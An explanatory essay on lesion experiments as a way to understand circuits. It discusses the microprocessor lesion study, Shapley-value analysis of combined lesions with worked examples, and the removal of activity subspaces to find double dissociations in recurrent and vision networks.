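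*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* lesioned each transistor by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw the first frame. Lesioning 186 of the transistors stopped exactly one game, and lesioning another 200 stopped two. Each of the rest stopped every game or none. A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs and another that only *Space Invaders* needs together form a double dissociation, so the chip contains many of them by the classical definition.

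None of these transistors is specialised for a game, because the chip runs all three games with the same kinds of simple instruction. If only one game uses a particular instruction when it starts, a transistor needed for that instruction will look specific to that game. The lesion correctly shows that only this game of the three needs the transistor, but it is a mistake to describe the transistor's function in terms of the game. Jonas and Kording expect that the apparent specialisation would not carry over to other games, and running a fourth game would have tested this directly.

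The choice of lesion and test also limits what Jonas and Kording could find. A transistor stuck "on" sends a false signal, and one stuck "off" might have stopped different games, just as replacing a network unit's activation with zero or with its mean can give different results. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the results cover only how the games start. Jonas and Kording say that lesions would be much more informative if they could control exactly which code the chip was running. Making the chip repeat a single operation, such as addition, might have led them to the circuit that adds.

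*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had already made a similar argument with a parable. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, selects the few whose only problem is the display, and finds that they all have a damaged video card. The neuropsychologist correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but this doesn't explain how a computer produces a picture. Jonas and Kording likewise regard locating a function as only the beginning of an explanation.

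The blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) reports that the experiment attracted wide attention and that *The Economist* called neuroscience's toolkit "faulty". Jonas and Kording make a weaker claim. They tested a naive use of the methods and accept that a brain differs from a chip, but they see little reason to think the methods would work better on a brain.

This may be too pessimistic about lesions. The chip has little redundancy, and losing any one of 44% of its transistors stops all three games, whereas most single lesions in a trained network have small effects. Lindsay considers networks a better test than a chip because their units, like neurons, combine many weighted inputs, and because they learn their tasks instead of following a design. Lindsay also sees an advantage in the fact that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Knowing that a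 chip contains adders may guide a researcher towards the right answer, whereas a researcher studying a network has to form a hypothesis from the lesions and test it with a new experiment.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes a stricter test, under which someone understands a circuit if they can predict the smallest change that would replace its current behaviour with another specified behaviour. The lesion results allow one such prediction, since they identify single transistors whose loss stops *Donkey Kong* but leaves the other games running. They would not help anyone make the chip subtract where it now adds, though an engineer who knows its circuits could do so.

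### Lesions in many combinations

Disabling redundant units one at a time doesn't reveal their role. If either of two units is enough for a task, disabling one leaves the task score unchanged, while disabling both lowers it from 1 to 0. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order of restoring the disabled units, which is 0.5 for each unit in this example.

A slightly larger network shows how the values divide credit when units have different roles. It succeeds if unit C and at least one of units A and B work.

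| Order of restoring the units | Unit that restores performance |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C restores performance in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3, and A and B have values of 1/6 each. Shapley values always add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the fully disabled one. Single lesions would give C a value of 1 and A and B values of 0, wrongly suggesting that A and B do nothing.

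Keinan and colleagues (2004) introduced this way of analysing lesions. Testing every combination of units soon becomes impossible, since 20 units already have more than a million combinations, so researchers sample random orders of the units. A thousand orders of 20 units take about 20,000 tests. If every gain lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of each unit's value is at most 0.016. Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values to rank the units of their *Space Invaders* network.

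Shapley values are the same for two units that can each do the job alone as for two units that are both necessary. Most of the combinations they average over are missing many units, and the remaining units may behave in ways they never do in the intact network. A unit that helps in some combinations and does equal harm in others gets a value of zero. It therefore makes sense to report the losses from single and paired lesions alongside the Shapley values.

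### Disabling directions instead of units

Failing to find a dissociation does not prove that two functions are inseparable, because the experimenter may have disabled the wrong kind of part. In a network with two units, task A might depend on half the sum of their activities and task B on half the difference. If the activities are 4 and 2, task A receives 3 and task B receives 1.

| What the experimenter removes | Activities left | Value for task A | Value for task B |
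|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 and 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | 4 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The direction in which both rise together | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 |
| The direction in which one rises as the other falls | 3 and 3 | 3 | 0 |

Disabling either unit disturbs both tasks, but removing a direction eliminates one task's information and leaves the other's intact. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched larger networks for two subspaces, each formed by a group of such directions, whose removal would produce a double dissociation.

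They trained 256-unit recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves from one moment to the next, on 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh. In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied mostly during one of these two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Earlier researchers had concluded from this kind of evidence that tanh networks are not modular.

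Saha and colleagues scored each pair of lesions by taking the smaller of the two intended losses and subtracting the larger of the two unintended ones. If the lesions cause losses of 0.6 and 0.5 on their target tasks, and 0.1 and 0.05 on the other tasks, the score is 0.4. Negative results count as zero.

| What they disabled | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Selected units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
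| Subspaces at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

These scores are higher than they look. An answer counted as correct if it was within 36 degrees of the target, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Even a lesion that abolished its target task would normally lower accuracy on that task by no more than about 0.8.

A flexible search might find apparent modules in any network, so its scores need to be compared with controls. In ten networks that had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the subspaces found by the search scored 0.26 on average. Random subspaces from equally distorted versions of the activity scored 0.001, and a search with shuffled answers scored 0.01. The search also failed, scoring 0.05 or less, on pairs of tasks that share most of their steps, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay. These results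 are good evidence that the dissociations come from the trained networks, not the search.

In the same networks, a direction could also carry information about the stimulus without being necessary for the task. Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best tracked the motion in the stimulus. It accounted for 77% of the motion's variation, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

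Saha and colleagues' results for image and language models are weaker because they come from searches for similar items, not from lesions. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, they looked for one subspace for a picture's content and another for its artistic style. A picture's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content subspace did. When the method was restricted to sorting single units into two groups, the ratio was close to 1. So the model represents content and style in separable directions, but nobody yet knows whether removing the content directions would ruin object recognition and spare judgements of texture. Saha and colleagues suggest testing this next.

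If brains also separate some functions only in this way, studies of patients will miss the separation. A stroke destroys cells, and when every cell in a region contributes to two functions, damage there will tend to impair both.
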